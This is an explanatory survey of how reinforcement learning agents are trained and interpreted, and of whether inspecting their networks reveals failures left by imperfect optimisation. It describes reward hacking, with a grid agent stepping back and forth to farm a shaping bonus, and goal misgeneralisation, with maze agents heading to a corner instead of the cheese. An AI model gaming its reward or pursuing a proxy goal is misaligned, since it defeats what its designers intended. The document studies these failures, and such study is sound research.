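# Understanding how capable reinforcement learning agents work, and finding the failures that imperfect optimisation leaves in them

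## Policies, rewards and the two claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn reward. Its designers supply a rule that scores what happens, rather than telling the agent what to do. They let it act over thousands or millions of rounds while an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agents trained this way have overtaken people at Atari games, Go, Dota and StarCraft, and developers now use the same method on language models. The finished agent usually makes its decisions with a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that nobody chose by hand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to read such networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how the models learn but not what they learn.

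In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made two claims. The first is that as agents become more capable, their networks may become harder to understand while the objectives behind them stay comparatively simple. The second is that people still need to inspect the networks, because imperfect optimisation leaves failures in them.

### An agent on a grid

In a simple example, an agent and a goal occupy different squares of an 11 by 11 grid. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the positions of the agent and the goal. At each step the agent takes an *action*, which is a move up, down, left or right. It then receives a *reward*, which is 1 if it has just reached the goal and 0 otherwise. According to *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), any learning problem of this kind reduces to these three signals.

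The *reward function* is the rule that assigns rewards. On the grid it takes one line of code. Nobody knows how to write the function down for a task such as driving a car, so designers often train a separate model to infer it from people's behaviour or stated preferences.

An agent should care about more than its next reward, so training aims at the *return*, the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

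$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches the goal on its sixth move collects a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while one that arrives on its twelfth move collects about 0.31. Discounting therefore favours short routes and keeps the return finite in tasks that never end.

A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. Under the best policy, a square beside the goal has a value of 1 and a square six moves away has a value of 0.59. The agent has to estimate these values from experience, and the estimate is its *value function*.

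In the experiments that matter here the policy is a neural network. It takes in the state, perhaps as a small greyscale picture of the grid, and puts out a probability for each of the four moves. The weights begin at random, so the agent wanders. Sooner or later it blunders into the goal. The algorithm then goes back over the moves of that episode and adjusts the weights θ after each one, in the simplest version by

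$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(G_t - V(s_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes the chosen move more probable in that state. The bracket compares the return that followed the move with the return the value function predicted. If the return was higher than predicted, the move becomes a little more likely in that state, and if it was lower, a little less. The constant α keeps each adjustment small. The value function, which is a second network or a second output of the same one, learns from the same returns to make better predictions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Michaud and colleagues used, refines this scheme by limiting how far a single update can shift the policy.

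After enough episodes, the agent walks straight to the goal. But training adjusts the weights only to increase the return, so the agent's method need not be one that a person could follow.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

Someone who watches the trained agent for ten minutes can tell that it takes a shortest path to the goal. Someone with many recordings of the agent can also predict its moves, for instance by fitting a statistical model to the recordings. Neither has learned how the network computes a move from the picture. This matters because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two networks can give the same outputs on every test and still run quite different computations, one of them robust and the other a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

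A *mechanistic account* explains a network's behaviour by the computations that its parts carry out, and researchers test it by intervening on those parts. For the grid agent, an account might claim that one group of units represents whether the goal is to the left or right of the agent, and that this group controls the probabilities of the two sideways moves. If researchers switch the group off, the agent should stop choosing correctly between left and right but still handle the vertical moves. If they force the group into the state that normally means "goal on the left", the agent should start moving left wherever the goal is. An account that fails these tests is wrong, however well it matches the recordings.

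*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The statistical model fitted to recordings does not meet this standard, because it cannot predict behaviour in situations unlike the recorded ones. The paper divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and check them. The first step is already hard because single units often respond to several unrelated things, so the architecture's own units are seldom the right parts to use in an explanation. Most explanations are also partial, because finding one pathway that contributes to a behaviour does not rule out others.

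Three tools recur in this work. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read information, such as the goal's column, from a network's internal activity. *Ablation* means switching off part of a network to see what that part does. An *attribution map*, or saliency map, is a picture of which parts of an input most affect a network's output. Only ablation changes the network's internals, so only ablation can by itself support a mechanistic account. A probe, for example, may well find the goal's column in activity that the policy never uses.

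### Where the two claims come from

Michaud and colleagues mainly study reward functions that a network has learned, and they make the two claims in a short passage on why reward functions deserve attention. They argue that as algorithms improve and agents become more competent, the agents' policies "could also become increasingly difficult to understand mechanistically". Objectives need not become harder to understand as well, because a simple objective can have intricate means of reaching it (they borrow an example about a drive to an airport). They expect human objectives to be too complicated to write out by hand, but those objectives stay about as complicated as they were, or become more complicated only slowly. Agents could become complicated quickly, so the gap between the two should widen.

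The paper presents all of this as expectation, using "may", "could" and "we expect", and reports no measurements to support it. It cites one source for the claim that policies become harder to understand, a blog post by Hubinger (2019) titled *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The post sets out the opinions of Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, but Hubinger warns that everything in it is his own reading of what Olah believes.

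The post gives the claim less support than the citation suggests. It describes a curve that Olah liked to draw, with no data behind it, of how well people can interpret models as the models get stronger. The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are hard to interpret, and Olah thought this was because they lack the capacity to form the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. The curve then rises because stronger models have crisper concepts, and Olah had found one image classifier, InceptionV1, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the curve to fall again only around human-level performance, as concepts stayed crisp but became alien. So over a long middle stretch the curve runs opposite to the 2020 claim, and the post's one concrete comparison is between image classifiers, which have no policy. Hubinger suspected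 that the final drop might disappear if the human interpreter had enough machine assistance.

Michaud and colleagues make the second claim in one sentence, writing that interpreting policies remains important because "it allows us to detect failure modes introduced by imperfect optimization". They give no example, but the hope was fairly common at the time. Hubinger's post lists auditing as the first benefit of interpretability. Developers would look inside a model before deploying it and, if it had learned the wrong thing, discard it and train another. Writing from an industry perspective, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) argued in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that a system's owners and operators need to trace an error to its origin after it happens.

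Michaud and colleagues note, however, that a fault in a learned reward function may be easier to find by examining the reward function directly than by examining a policy trained on it. Researchers could then inspect the reward function for some failures and the policy for others, but this only works if they can tell which failures to look for in each.

### Three sources of failure

Michaud and colleagues note that when an agent trained on a learned reward fails at its task, it is often unclear whether the reward function was wrong or training did not find a good policy for it. We can set up each case deliberately on the grid.

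**Reward error** is a difference between the reward function used in training and what the designers wanted. Suppose the designers, hoping to speed up learning, add a bonus of 1 for every move that brings the agent nearer the goal, forget to deduct anything for moving away, and end the episode when the agent arrives. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, stepping into the goal from the neighbouring square is worth 2, while stepping back and forth beside it forever is worth about 4.7, so the best possible policy under this reward never reaches the goal. An agent that finds this policy has maximised the training reward, and more training will not help. Getting a high score by means that the designers did not want is called *reward hacking*. Such mistakes are easy to make in real systems because, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report, the systems' owners often have no clear picture of what they want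 to optimise.

**Imperfect optimisation** is training that ends with a policy other than the best one for its reward function. Suppose the reward is correct again, but the grid now has a wall. Early in training, the agent finds a twelve-move route round the wall. Because this route earns reward, the agent tries other moves less and less, and it never finds the gap that would have let it reach the goal in six. The six-move route has a return of 0.59 and the twelve-move route 0.31, so the *optimisation shortfall*, the return lost, is 0.28. A worse failure can be harder to detect. If the agent succeeds from almost every starting square but gets stuck from one in a hundred, its average return drops by about one per cent, which nobody would notice on the training curve.

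Measuring the shortfall exactly requires knowing the best policy, which is rarely possible outside small problems. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) covers 155 popular benchmark environments for which a complete table of states and outcomes exists, so the best policy can be computed. Within five million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of them but not in the other 60. Imperfect optimisation is therefore common even in tasks small enough to write out in full, although these counts do not show how much return was lost in the 60 failures or whether the loss would have mattered.

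**Misgeneralisation** is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of something that only coincided with the reward in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the upper right corner. In those mazes, a policy that heads for the cheese and a policy that heads for the corner make the same moves and collect the same returns. When the researchers placed the cheese at random, the agents ignored it and went to the corner.

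An agent that heads for the wrong place fails differently from one that gets lost. Using a grid much like the one above, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable various paths were for an agent pursuing some goal square and for a mechanism pursuing nothing. They put the probability that the path to the old goal position was goal-directed at 0.9999, the same as for a policy that found the goal wherever it was. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when off it, the probability was 0.07. Researchers call this last kind of failure a capability failure. It tends to do less harm than pursuing the wrong goal, because an incompetent agent achieves little.

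Misgeneralisation can occur without any shortage of information. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to collect apples on a grid where monsters attacked it and shields protected it. Apples earned reward and shields earned none. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, and the agent learned to favour shields. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which had experienced the grid without monsters, did not do this. Shah and colleagues explain that, in general, two settings of the weights can both do well in training but behave differently afterwards, and which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases and on chance.

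This makes misgeneralisation an awkward fit for the second claim. The corner-seeking policy has no optimisation shortfall, because no policy does better on the training grid and perfect optimisation would not favour the goal-seeker over it. Strictly speaking, then, its failure is not one of optimisation. Michaud and colleagues do not define imperfect optimisation narrowly enough to rule out a broader reading that covers every situation the agent might ever meet, under which the corner-seeker is far from optimal. But that reading blurs a practical difference, because longer training on the same grid can remove a shortfall but cannot separate two policies that earn the same reward. In both misgeneralisation and imperfect optimisation, the reward function is correct and the fault is in the policy, so inspecting the reward function alone would not reveal it. Misgeneralisation is therefore another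 reason to examine the policy.

### What the evidence has to settle

Each claim raises a question that can be tested. The first is whether agents get harder to understand as they become more capable. Answering it requires agents of different strength and a fair measure of how far people got in understanding each one. It is easy to conclude that an agent is harder to understand when its network is only larger or people have put less effort into studying it. The second question is whether looking inside agents finds failures that scores and tests miss. Much research has assumed that it does. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding leads to safer systems largely untested, and they ask whether simpler methods could do the same jobs equally well. The corner-seeking agent shows why the comparison matters. Moving the goal once reveals its failure without anyone inspecting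 its network, but only if a tester thinks of moving the goal.

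## Theory: why a policy can be harder to understand than its objective

Michaud and colleagues took their example of the drive to the airport from Yudkowsky (2008), who wrote it for a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* and told it at greater length in an essay of the same year, *Belief in Intelligence*. A visitor to a strange city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor has no idea which way the friend will go at each junction, but is confident before getting into the car that the journey will end at the airport. The visitor would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city and had to take a completely different route.

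The visitor does need to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. None of this concerns any particular street. But the last two are assumptions about the friend's competence, and the prediction is only as reliable as those two assumptions. If the friend doesn't know that a bridge has closed, the visitor can't use the destination to predict where the car will get stuck.

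One reader of the essay objected that this is unremarkable. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room for months ahead, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Yet the thermostat's mechanism is trivial. Steps can therefore be hard to predict because the mechanism behind them is complicated, or just because the observer lacks information about the surroundings. The visitor may fail to predict the driver's turns only because they don't have a map. So the example of the driver shows that someone can predict a result from a goal without predicting the steps, but not that whatever produces the steps is complicated. To show that, we need some measure of complication.

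### Short descriptions and long computations

One measure of an object's complexity is its *description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs the object. K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount that is the same for every object.

A perfectly optimal policy has a short description whenever its task does. The program needs the rules of the environment E, the reward function R, and a planning procedure P that works out the best action in each state. Therefore

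$$K(\pi^*) \le K(E) + K(R) + K(P) + c$$

where π* is the optimal policy and c is the small cost of joining the parts together. A standard choice for P is value iteration, which keeps a table with one value for each state and repeatedly passes value back from rewarding states to the states that lead to them, until the table stops changing. It takes a dozen lines of code and works for any environment small enough to tabulate. For the agent on the grid, all three parts fit on a page. Perfect play at Go has a short description too, since the rules are short and the procedure is to search every continuation to the end, although no computer could ever finish running it.

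The computation that turns the description into actions is large, as the puzzle Sokoban shows. A warehouse keeper must push boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The rules and the reward take only a few lines to write. Yet Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that deciding whether a level has a solution is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every large level, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This is a worst-case result, so many levels can still be easy, and the ones an agent meets in training may be among them.

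A neural network usually has a fixed number of steps in which to produce each move, so it cannot run the short program on a hard level. Training has to give it a substitute for the search, such as rules of thumb, remembered patterns or a shortened search. Researchers have examined the inside of a network that plays Sokoban to find out which of these it uses. If the common belief about PSPACE is right, every such substitute must fail on some levels once the levels are large enough. A policy can therefore make mistakes on hard tasks even when it has been trained carefully.

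### What mistakes add

Mistakes change the description length because the short program describes only what the agent ought to do. As an illustration, take an environment with 1,000 states and 4 actions, exactly one of which is best in each state. An agent acts optimally except in 10 states, where it takes a wrong action, and neither the states nor the actions follow any pattern. To describe this agent, we start from the optimal policy and add a list of exceptions. The list has to pick out 10 states from 1,000, and then one of three wrong actions for each:

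$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{10} + 10 \log_2 3 \approx 78 + 16 = 94 \text{ bits}$$

The reward function provides none of those 94 bits, because it is the same whether the agent makes these ten mistakes, ten others or none. The list usually can't be shortened much either. There are about 2⁹⁴ possible lists and far fewer short programs, so programs under 84 bits could describe fewer than one list in 800, even if the environment, the reward and the planner are already known.

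This is the strongest reason for inspecting the policy, but it holds only if the mistakes are arbitrary. If the agent instead goes wrong wherever the best plan needs more than three moves of foresight, it might make hundreds of mistakes, and a few extra words in the description of the planner would cover them all. Other mistakes fall between these extremes because they share a cause that nobody would guess from the task, such as one faulty unit that responds to a wall as if it were open floor. A mechanistic account is most useful for these, because it could replace a long list of failures with one fault. Truly arbitrary mistakes have no explanation shorter than the list itself, even inside the network, so a tester has to find them one at a time. With 1,000 states, a tester can try them all, but one who tried 100 at random would have about a one in three chance of missing all ten mistakes.

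Someone can have a short, exact description of a network without understanding how it works. A training run is a program, so the code, environment, reward function and random seed together describe the finished network exactly, including its mistakes, provided the hardware gives repeatable results. Someone with all four could reproduce the network and still not know how it chooses a move.

The same arithmetic is a problem for the first claim. Listing 100 arbitrary mistakes takes about 620 bits, and a policy that takes an arbitrary action in every state needs 2,000. So on a fixed task, an agent that makes fewer mistakes has a shorter description. For capable agents to be more complicated, they must also act in richer environments, or the difficulty must lie in how they compute their actions and not in the length of the description. Michaud and colleagues do not say which they mean. Both are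 plausible, but only the second could explain why an agent that does the same task better would be harder to understand.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the goal

We can call the ten exceptions mistakes only if we know what the agent was meant to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could infer this from behaviour alone. They were thinking of people, who depart from rationality in systematic ways. The observer therefore has to infer both the person's reward function and their *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes the person's biases. They assume the observer knows everything about the environment and what the person would do in every state.

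A policy alone does not determine which reward function an agent is pursuing, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner outputs the policy whatever reward function it receives. This holds for every policy, not only in the worst case. For example, an agent that walks past the cheese to the corner of a maze may have the corner as its goal and be good at reaching it, or have the cheese as its goal and be very bad at finding it.

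The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the agent cares about nothing and merely happens to follow this policy. In another, it receives a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does and greedily collects it. In a third, it receives a penalty for whatever it does and always picks the worst action available. All three are nearly as short as an explanation can be. Any correct pair of planner p and reward function R produces the policy π when one is applied to the other, so the policy cannot be much longer to describe than the pair:

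$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c$$

A short program can build each of the absurd pairs from the policy. A similarly short program can reverse the sign of both planner and reward without changing the behaviour. This turns an agent that likes something and pursues it competently into one that hates it and is perversely drawn to it.

These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. They show only that the absurd explanations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation of a human being would be much longer, and they support this with examples. A full account of someone's biases would have to state, for instance, why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another result covers only the worst case. For any policy an observer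 adopts on a person's behalf, there is a reward function under which that policy loses at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function. The loss under the person's actual reward function may be much smaller.

Designers of reinforcement learning agents know more than someone watching a stranger, because they have the reward function they trained on and can, in principle, count departures from it. But they cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the agent is pursuing that reward badly or pursuing something else well. Langosco and colleagues put probabilities on this question for their grid agents, but they first had to assume that the goal, if there was one, was to reach some square. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative assumptions* and argue that no amount of observation can supply them. Their theorems concern behaviour, so looking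 inside the network could still narrow the choice of planners. For example, if the network visibly searches for routes to the corner, the explanation that it is seeking the cheese fits poorly. Someone would still have to decide which quantity inside the network counts as its goal.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Finding the mechanisms inside a network can also take a lot of computation. Many mechanistic accounts start from a *circuit*, a subset of a network's units that reproduces some behaviour when researchers switch off the rest. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how the computation needed to find circuits grows with the network. In one basic version of the problem, researchers look for a circuit within a given size limit that produces the same output as the whole network on a single input.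 Checking every candidate soon becomes impractical, since 100 units contain about 17 trillion different sets of ten.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that many problems of this kind are NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network would also give fast solutions to thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and logic that have no known fast method. Restricting the search to shallow networks does not remove the difficulty, and for many versions of the problem, neither does accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest or a method that is right only with high probability. They also show that finding a circuit that matches the network on known inputs differs in difficulty from finding one that matches it on all inputs. A circuit of the first kind can seem faithful but may fail to match the network on untested inputs, which are the ones that matter when looking for rare failures.

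More modest goals are feasible. A *quasi-minimal* circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known breaking point, a unit whose removal destroys the behaviour, but it may contain superfluous units. To find one, a researcher switches off units one after another until the behaviour breaks, then restores the last one. The units still on form a working circuit, the restored unit is a breaking point, and the search takes at most one test per unit. The circuit is useful for controlling the behaviour, though it may be too large to explain much.

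The hardness results apply only to the worst case, and the networks that training produces may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that too little is known about real networks to justify a more favourable assumption. They also point out that existing methods for finding circuits often disagree or return circuits that do not behave like the original network. They take this as a sign that the problem is no easier in practice than in theory, though it could equally be a sign that the methods are immature. The proofs cover multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of network that also forms part of the transformers used in language models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) continues the work on dependable methods by studying automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

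For the first claim, it matters that the difficulty grows with the number of units and not with the agent's skill. An unskilled agent with a large network can be as hard to search as a highly skilled one of the same size. These results therefore connect capability with difficulty only to the extent that capable agents need larger networks.

### Olah's curve

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* presents Hubinger's account of what Olah believed, including a curve on which interpretability falls, rises up to about human level, and then falls again. Olah replied under the post that it described his views fairly accurately.

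Description length explains part of the curve. "Always move left" takes few bits to describe, a half-trained agent takes many because it has a long list of exceptions, and an agent that has mastered the task takes few again. If weak models rely on confused concepts, as Olah thought, we should expect them to make irregular mistakes. The curve falls at the end because a network without enough compute for a full search needs helpful intermediate concepts, and nothing in training favours the ones that people already have.

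When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would fall on the curve, Olah said he could only speculate. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, but hoped that people could understand them with effort. He imagined the decline as a slope, with useful concepts taking more and more work to absorb. On that view, understanding superhuman agents would be possible but take a lot of work. Researchers have since looked for such concepts in board-game programs.

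Olah was optimistic because he believed that enough effort could turn a network into code that people can read, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. Another reader asked how exact the translation would have to be. Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team but was not speaking for him, suggested that the readable version should be able to replace the network without changing its final accuracy. That standard is too loose for finding rare failures. In the 1,000-state example, a translation could make ten mistakes, all in different states from the original's ten, and still have the same accuracy. An auditor who relied on it would look for failures in the wrong states.

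Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who later reviewed the post, found the evidence for the rising part of the curve weak. It came from image classifiers whose concepts looked close to human ones, but nobody yet knew in detail how the networks constructed those concepts. When researchers searched widely for the image that most strongly activates a given unit, they often got bizarre, unrecognisable pictures, which suggested to Filan that they had misjudged what the unit represents. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find in a network. People easily understand many of each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to find those concepts in the brain's wiring. This last objection most weakens the curve as a forecast, because Olah's argument was about how clear the concepts are, whereas Adolfi and colleagues' results concern how much computation it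 takes to locate anything in the network, and clearer concepts need not reduce that computation.

### Whether objectives stay simple

The first claim compares policies with objectives, so it needs the objectives to stay simple as well. Nothing in the mathematics ensures this. In the 1,000-state environment any deterministic policy fits in 2,000 bits, two for each state, while a reward function that assigned an arbitrary eight-bit number to every combination of state and action would take 32,000. Michaud and colleagues mention a well-known technique, *potential shaping*, that makes the same point. Designers give every state an arbitrary score Φ and replace the reward for a move from s to s′ with

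$$R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The best policy stays the same however intricate the scores are. Objectives are simpler than policies when people choose simple objectives, such as winning at Go.

For many tasks, designers train the reward function instead of writing it. The reward model used to train a language model is often itself a large language model adapted to output a score, and people can read its weights no better than they can read the policy's. Michaud and colleagues found that a reward network had learned a different rule from the one they intended, even on an 11 by 11 grid where the true reward takes one line to write. Armstrong and Mindermann repeat the common view that a reward function usually describes a task much more succinctly than a policy does, but they argue that a faithful account of what a person wants, and of how that person falls short of it, would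 be very complicated.

One argument for the claim is that judging is often easier than doing. Anyone can check at a glance that every box in a Sokoban level stands on a marked square, even if finding the pushes takes hours. On tasks like this, the reward function can stay small however elaborate the policy becomes. The claim is less certain when judging also takes skill. To score a long mathematical argument or a large program, a reward model may need abilities close to those of the agent that wrote it, and would then have to grow along with the agent. Michaud and colleagues expected only that *human* objectives would grow slowly in complexity, which may well be true even if the reward models that approximate those objectives keep getting larger.

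A deeper objection is that a trained agent may not have its reward function as an objective at all. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward works by strengthening whatever computations led to it. In the update rule for the grid agent, the return only scales a change to the weights, and nothing requires the network to represent the return. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the computations for recognising rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. If the robot later learns that the button changes its weights, nothing in its history gives it a reason to press the button as an end in itself.

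Turner argues, against a common view, that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in sight, training that favours reaching the goal also favours reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures whose aim is genetic fitness. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the best policy for a reward function. Turner considers them irrelevant to agents in the real world, which cannot explore in the way the theorems require because trying every action at least once would soon destroy them.

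The dispute is partly about which agents Turner's argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the essay, reports gwern's reply that reward *is* the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The reply is strong for agents that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, because they use the objective to choose what to do. In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without giving it a model of the environment to plan with. PPO is one of these methods, so the argument covers the agents on the grid and in the cheese mazes. Turner also expected agents to acquire some weaker motives related to reward, and he left open what happens when a language model, which has read about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins, is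 trained in the same way.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the measure of success that guides learning from the states an agent acts to bring about, and notes that after training stops, the agent keeps choosing actions but no longer learns. Reward is a goal in the first sense, but Turner denies that it must also be one in the second.

The bound on description length holds whoever is right, because it concerns what an optimal policy does, not what the network represents. But the airport prediction depends on the answer, because the visitor had to know that the friend wanted to reach the airport. If training produces a collection of habits that happened to earn reward, nobody can use even a simple reward function to predict where the agent will end up when conditions change.

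## Experiments that separate a wrong reward from poor optimisation

When a trained agent performs badly, its designers usually have one number to go on, the return it collected. To tell whether the reward or the training is at fault, they need two more. One is the best return that any policy could collect on the objective they intended. The other is the intended return of the policy that is best for the reward they trained on. Write J(π) for the return of a policy π on the intended objective, π* for the best policy on that objective, π_R for the best policy on the training reward R, and π for the policy that training produced. The loss then splits in two:

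$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_R)}_{\text{reward part}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_R) - J(\pi)}_{\text{optimisation part}}$$

The reward part is the loss the designers would suffer even if training optimised the reward perfectly. The optimisation part is the further loss caused by training missing that optimum.

Suppose that, under the reward the designers intended, the ideal policy would get a return of 100, the best policy for the training reward would get 70, and the trained policy gets 55. The trained policy falls 45 short of the ideal, 30 because the reward is wrong and 15 because optimisation is imperfect. Perfect optimisation would recover the 15. If the best policy for the training reward would instead get 20, the shortfall is still 45, but the reward accounts for 80 and optimisation for −35. Imperfect optimisation has then limited the harm from the bad reward, and perfect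 optimisation would lower the return from 55 to 20.

In the grid with the faulty bonus for approaching the goal, an agent can collect the bonus forever by stepping back and forth. An agent that starts six moves away and hasn't discovered this walks to the goal, for an intended return of 0.59. A perfectly optimised agent would step back and forth instead, for an intended return of zero.

The optimisation part can be negative only because J measures the intended objective, not the training reward, on which no policy beats π_R. The split also becomes ambiguous when several policies tie for best on the training reward. For the corner-seeking maze agents, for example, the designers could attribute the whole loss after the cheese moves to either part, depending on which of the tied policies they call π_R.

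Nobody knows π_R outside toy problems, so the usual substitute is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. It can make a sound reward look bad if the algorithm fails to optimise it. It can also miss errors in a bad reward if the trained policy happens to behave well during the test. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable it heads for C, the outcome the user likes least.

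### How far agents fall short of their own best experience

*Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) compares an agent's average performance with the best experience it produced during training, which stands in for the unknown optimum. If the agent sometimes plays very well but its average play remains poor, it has found good behaviour through exploration but its network has failed to learn it. If the best and the average are close, the agent hasn't found anything better to learn from.

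In a deterministic environment the best experience is a single trajectory, the highest-scoring sequence of moves so far, and anyone can replay it to confirm the score. Where chance plays a part, Berseth averaged the top 5 per cent of episodes instead, either from the whole of training or from recent experience only. To compare games with different scoring, he divided the gap by the improvement over the untrained agent:

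$$\text{gap} = \frac{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{policy}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{start}}}$$

An agent that started at 0, once managed 100 and now averages 32 has a gap of 0.68.

Berseth found about the same figure across five Atari games chosen to represent the full set. He tested PPO and DQN, an older algorithm that estimates the return of each action and usually takes the highest, with four random seeds for each experiment. Across the difficult environments, the best experience was two to three times better than the learned policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for its scarce rewards, the average return stayed near zero even though the agent produced many high-scoring episodes. There was almost no gap on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task that current algorithms handle easily. Longer training generally did not close the gap. In a summary of the work, Berseth says this is most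 surprising for DQN, which stores its recent experience and can keep learning from it.

Two common improvements widened the gap. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states raised the agents' returns, but it raised the returns of their best experience by more. Replacing a three-layer network with the much deeper ResNet-18 did the same in two Atari games, and the gap on HalfCheetah grew as Berseth added layers. If this holds generally, larger networks, which are harder to search for mechanisms, may also fall further short of their best experience.

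A serious weakness of the estimate is that the top 5 per cent of episodes includes lucky ones. If an agent's returns follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 50, its top 5 per cent average about 203, so it shows a twofold gap even if no policy could average more than 100. Berseth accepts that the measure may overestimate what a policy could achieve, so he repeated the test in deterministic games, where replaying the best trajectory rules out luck in the environment. The gap remained. But DQN also makes some moves at random to explore, and when he turned these off in a small version of Breakout, the agent came close to its top 5 per cent. Much of the gap in that game therefore came from random exploration rather than a failure to learn.

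The measure can also be too low, because it compares the agent only with behaviour the agent has already found. The grid agent that settles on a twelve-move route round the wall and never discovers the gap would show no shortfall on this measure, although its true shortfall is 0.28. The training reward in these games is the score itself, so the results concern only the optimisation part of the loss. They support the premise that shortfalls from imperfect optimisation are common and large. They don't show whether the agent loses return by playing slightly weakly everywhere or by failing badly in a few states. Inspecting a network could locate only the second kind of failure.

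### Language models that stop exploring

Developers train language models for mathematics and programming by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is correct. When a question has a single correct answer, this reward is close to what the designers want, so a disappointing result suggests poor optimisation. The policy's actions are *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that the model writes one at a time.

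The usual warning sign is a fall in *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) gives the standard definition, where s_t is the question plus everything written so far:

$$H_t = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\log \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

The policy's entropy is the entropy at each token, averaged over all tokens and answers. If the model gives four tokens a probability of 25 per cent each, the entropy at that point is 1.39. If it gives one of them 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.17. *Entropy collapse* is a rapid fall in the policy's entropy to a very low level early in training.

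Entropy collapse stops learning because the algorithm can only reinforce what the model tries. Many developers use GRPO, a relative of PPO that draws several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the model writes nearly the same answer every time, all the rewards equal the average, so the weights don't change. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result, that without entropy control the policy's entropy limits the size of the final updates.

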